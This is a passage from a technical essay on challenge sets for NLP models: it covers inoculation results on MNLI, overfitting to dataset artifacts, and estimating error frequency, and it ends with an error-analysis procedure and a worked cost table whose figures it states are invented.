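One challenge set added "and false is not true" to the second sentence of MNLI pairs. The addition doesn't change the right answer, but models that treated "not" as a sign of contradiction did much worse. After training on just 100 such examples, an inference model called ESIM recovered more than 90% of the lost accuracy while still doing well on ordinary MNLI. Liu and colleagues concluded that this challenge set had exposed a gap in the training data. But further training hardly helped with misspelled words.

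This is a good objection to the claim that a failed challenge set proves a model incapable, but not to the 2017 argument, which predicts that models will fail on whatever their training data lack. Users get the same wrong answer whether the cause is a gap in the data or a weakness in the model, so the distinction matters mainly to developers, who can fix the data more easily.

Recovery after training on a few examples does not prove that a model has learned the phenomenon. ESIM may only have learned to ignore the phrase "and false is not true". On a set about numerical reasoning, training on 100 examples also closed the whole gap, but accuracy on ordinary MNLI fell substantially. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could correctly label more than 80% of that set. For instance, the second sentence contained "more than" or "less than" in 35% of the examples, and 95% of those were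 neutral.

Later studies found similar problems. In *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), training on a few hundred altered examples about tables improved a model's results on such examples but worsened them on the original tests. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) also discusses the possibility that a model overfits to accidental patterns in a challenge set.

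A better check is to test the same phenomenon with examples from another source, as He did by comparing HANS with similar pairs from MNLI. If a model fails on natural, templated and edited examples, their format probably doesn't explain the failure.

### How often the errors occur and whether they matter

A challenge set does not measure how often a failure will happen in use. Google's 54.2% failure rate on sentences like "The food is not poor" could affect many customers or hardly any. Bowman and Dahl point out that any imperfect model would score zero on a test built entirely from its own errors.

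A researcher can estimate how often a model fails on a phenomenon by counting how often the phenomenon occurs and multiplying that frequency by the model's error rate on it. The test examples must be typical of the phenomenon, because the error rate will be too high if someone chose them for having made a model fail. The breakers in 2017 chose their examples this way. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a panel had gotten wrong at least once, and they say that their test is not a sample of everyday questions.

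Several methods avoid this bias. FreqBLiMP varies word frequency while keeping the grammar the same, and Godbole and Jia selected natural sentences to which a language model assigned low probability. A program can also search ordinary text for a construction, so that people label only the examples it finds. The program must find unusual forms of the construction as well as obvious ones, or the sample will be too easy.

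Rare errors often don't matter, and a developer with limited time should not try to fix all of them. But frequency alone is a poor guide to importance. Misreading a joke in a film review does almost no harm, whereas canceling the wrong order annoys a customer. A rare error can also become more frequent, because users who discover it may trigger it again on purpose, as Ettinger and colleagues warned. Developers therefore need to find an error and estimate its harm before they can decide to ignore it.

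### A procedure for error analysis

These results suggest a way to examine a system before people use it:

1. **List the phenomena.** Grammars, earlier error analyses and users' complaints are good sources. The list should separate cases where a phenomenon changes the right answer from those where it does not, because a system that ignores negation gets most negated QNLI examples right.
2. **Sample by phenomenon.** For each one, the researcher searches text like that in use until there are enough examples, perhaps 100, and records how much text this took. Minimal pairs and templates can add cases that are too rare to find, but their results need a separate score. A second person should check the labels.
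3. **Report each error rate with its interval.** The Wilson interval suits small samples of unrelated examples. Sentences from the same template need a wider interval that allows for their similarity. To compare two systems, the researcher should test both on the same examples and analyze the difference on each one, which Miller shows is usually more precise than comparing two averages.
4. **Weight by cost in use.** The expected cost of a phenomenon is its share of the inputs, times its error rate, times the cost of one error.

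Suppose a shop uses a program to act on customers' messages. The figures below are invented, except for the intervals, which are calculated from the test results. A delayed reply counts as a loss of 1 unit, and a wrongly canceled order counts as a loss of 10.

| Phenomenon | Share of messages | Errors in test | 95% interval for error rate | Errors per 100,000 messages | Cost of one error | Total cost |
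|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Misspelled product name | 5% | 8 of 100 | 4% to 15% | 400 | 1 | 400 |
| Contrastive negation ("cancel the lamp, not the chair") | 1% | 30 of 100 | 22% to 40% | 300 | 10 | 3,000 |
| Double negation ("don't not send it") | 0.2% | 20 of 50 | 28% to 54% | 80 | 10 | 800 |

Misspellings cause the most errors, but contrastive negation costs more than seven times as much. Contrastive negation remains the more costly of the two across the intervals, since misspellings would cost at most about 750 units and contrastive negation at least about 2,200. The cost intervals for misspellings and double negation overlap, so the shop would need more examples to decide which of those to fix first.

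The shop should also read the program's mistakes on a random sample of messages. Such a sample will miss most rare phenomena, but it can reveal common problems that nobody thought to put on the list. After each fix, the shop needs new test examples, because a program adjusted to the old ones may have learned only those.
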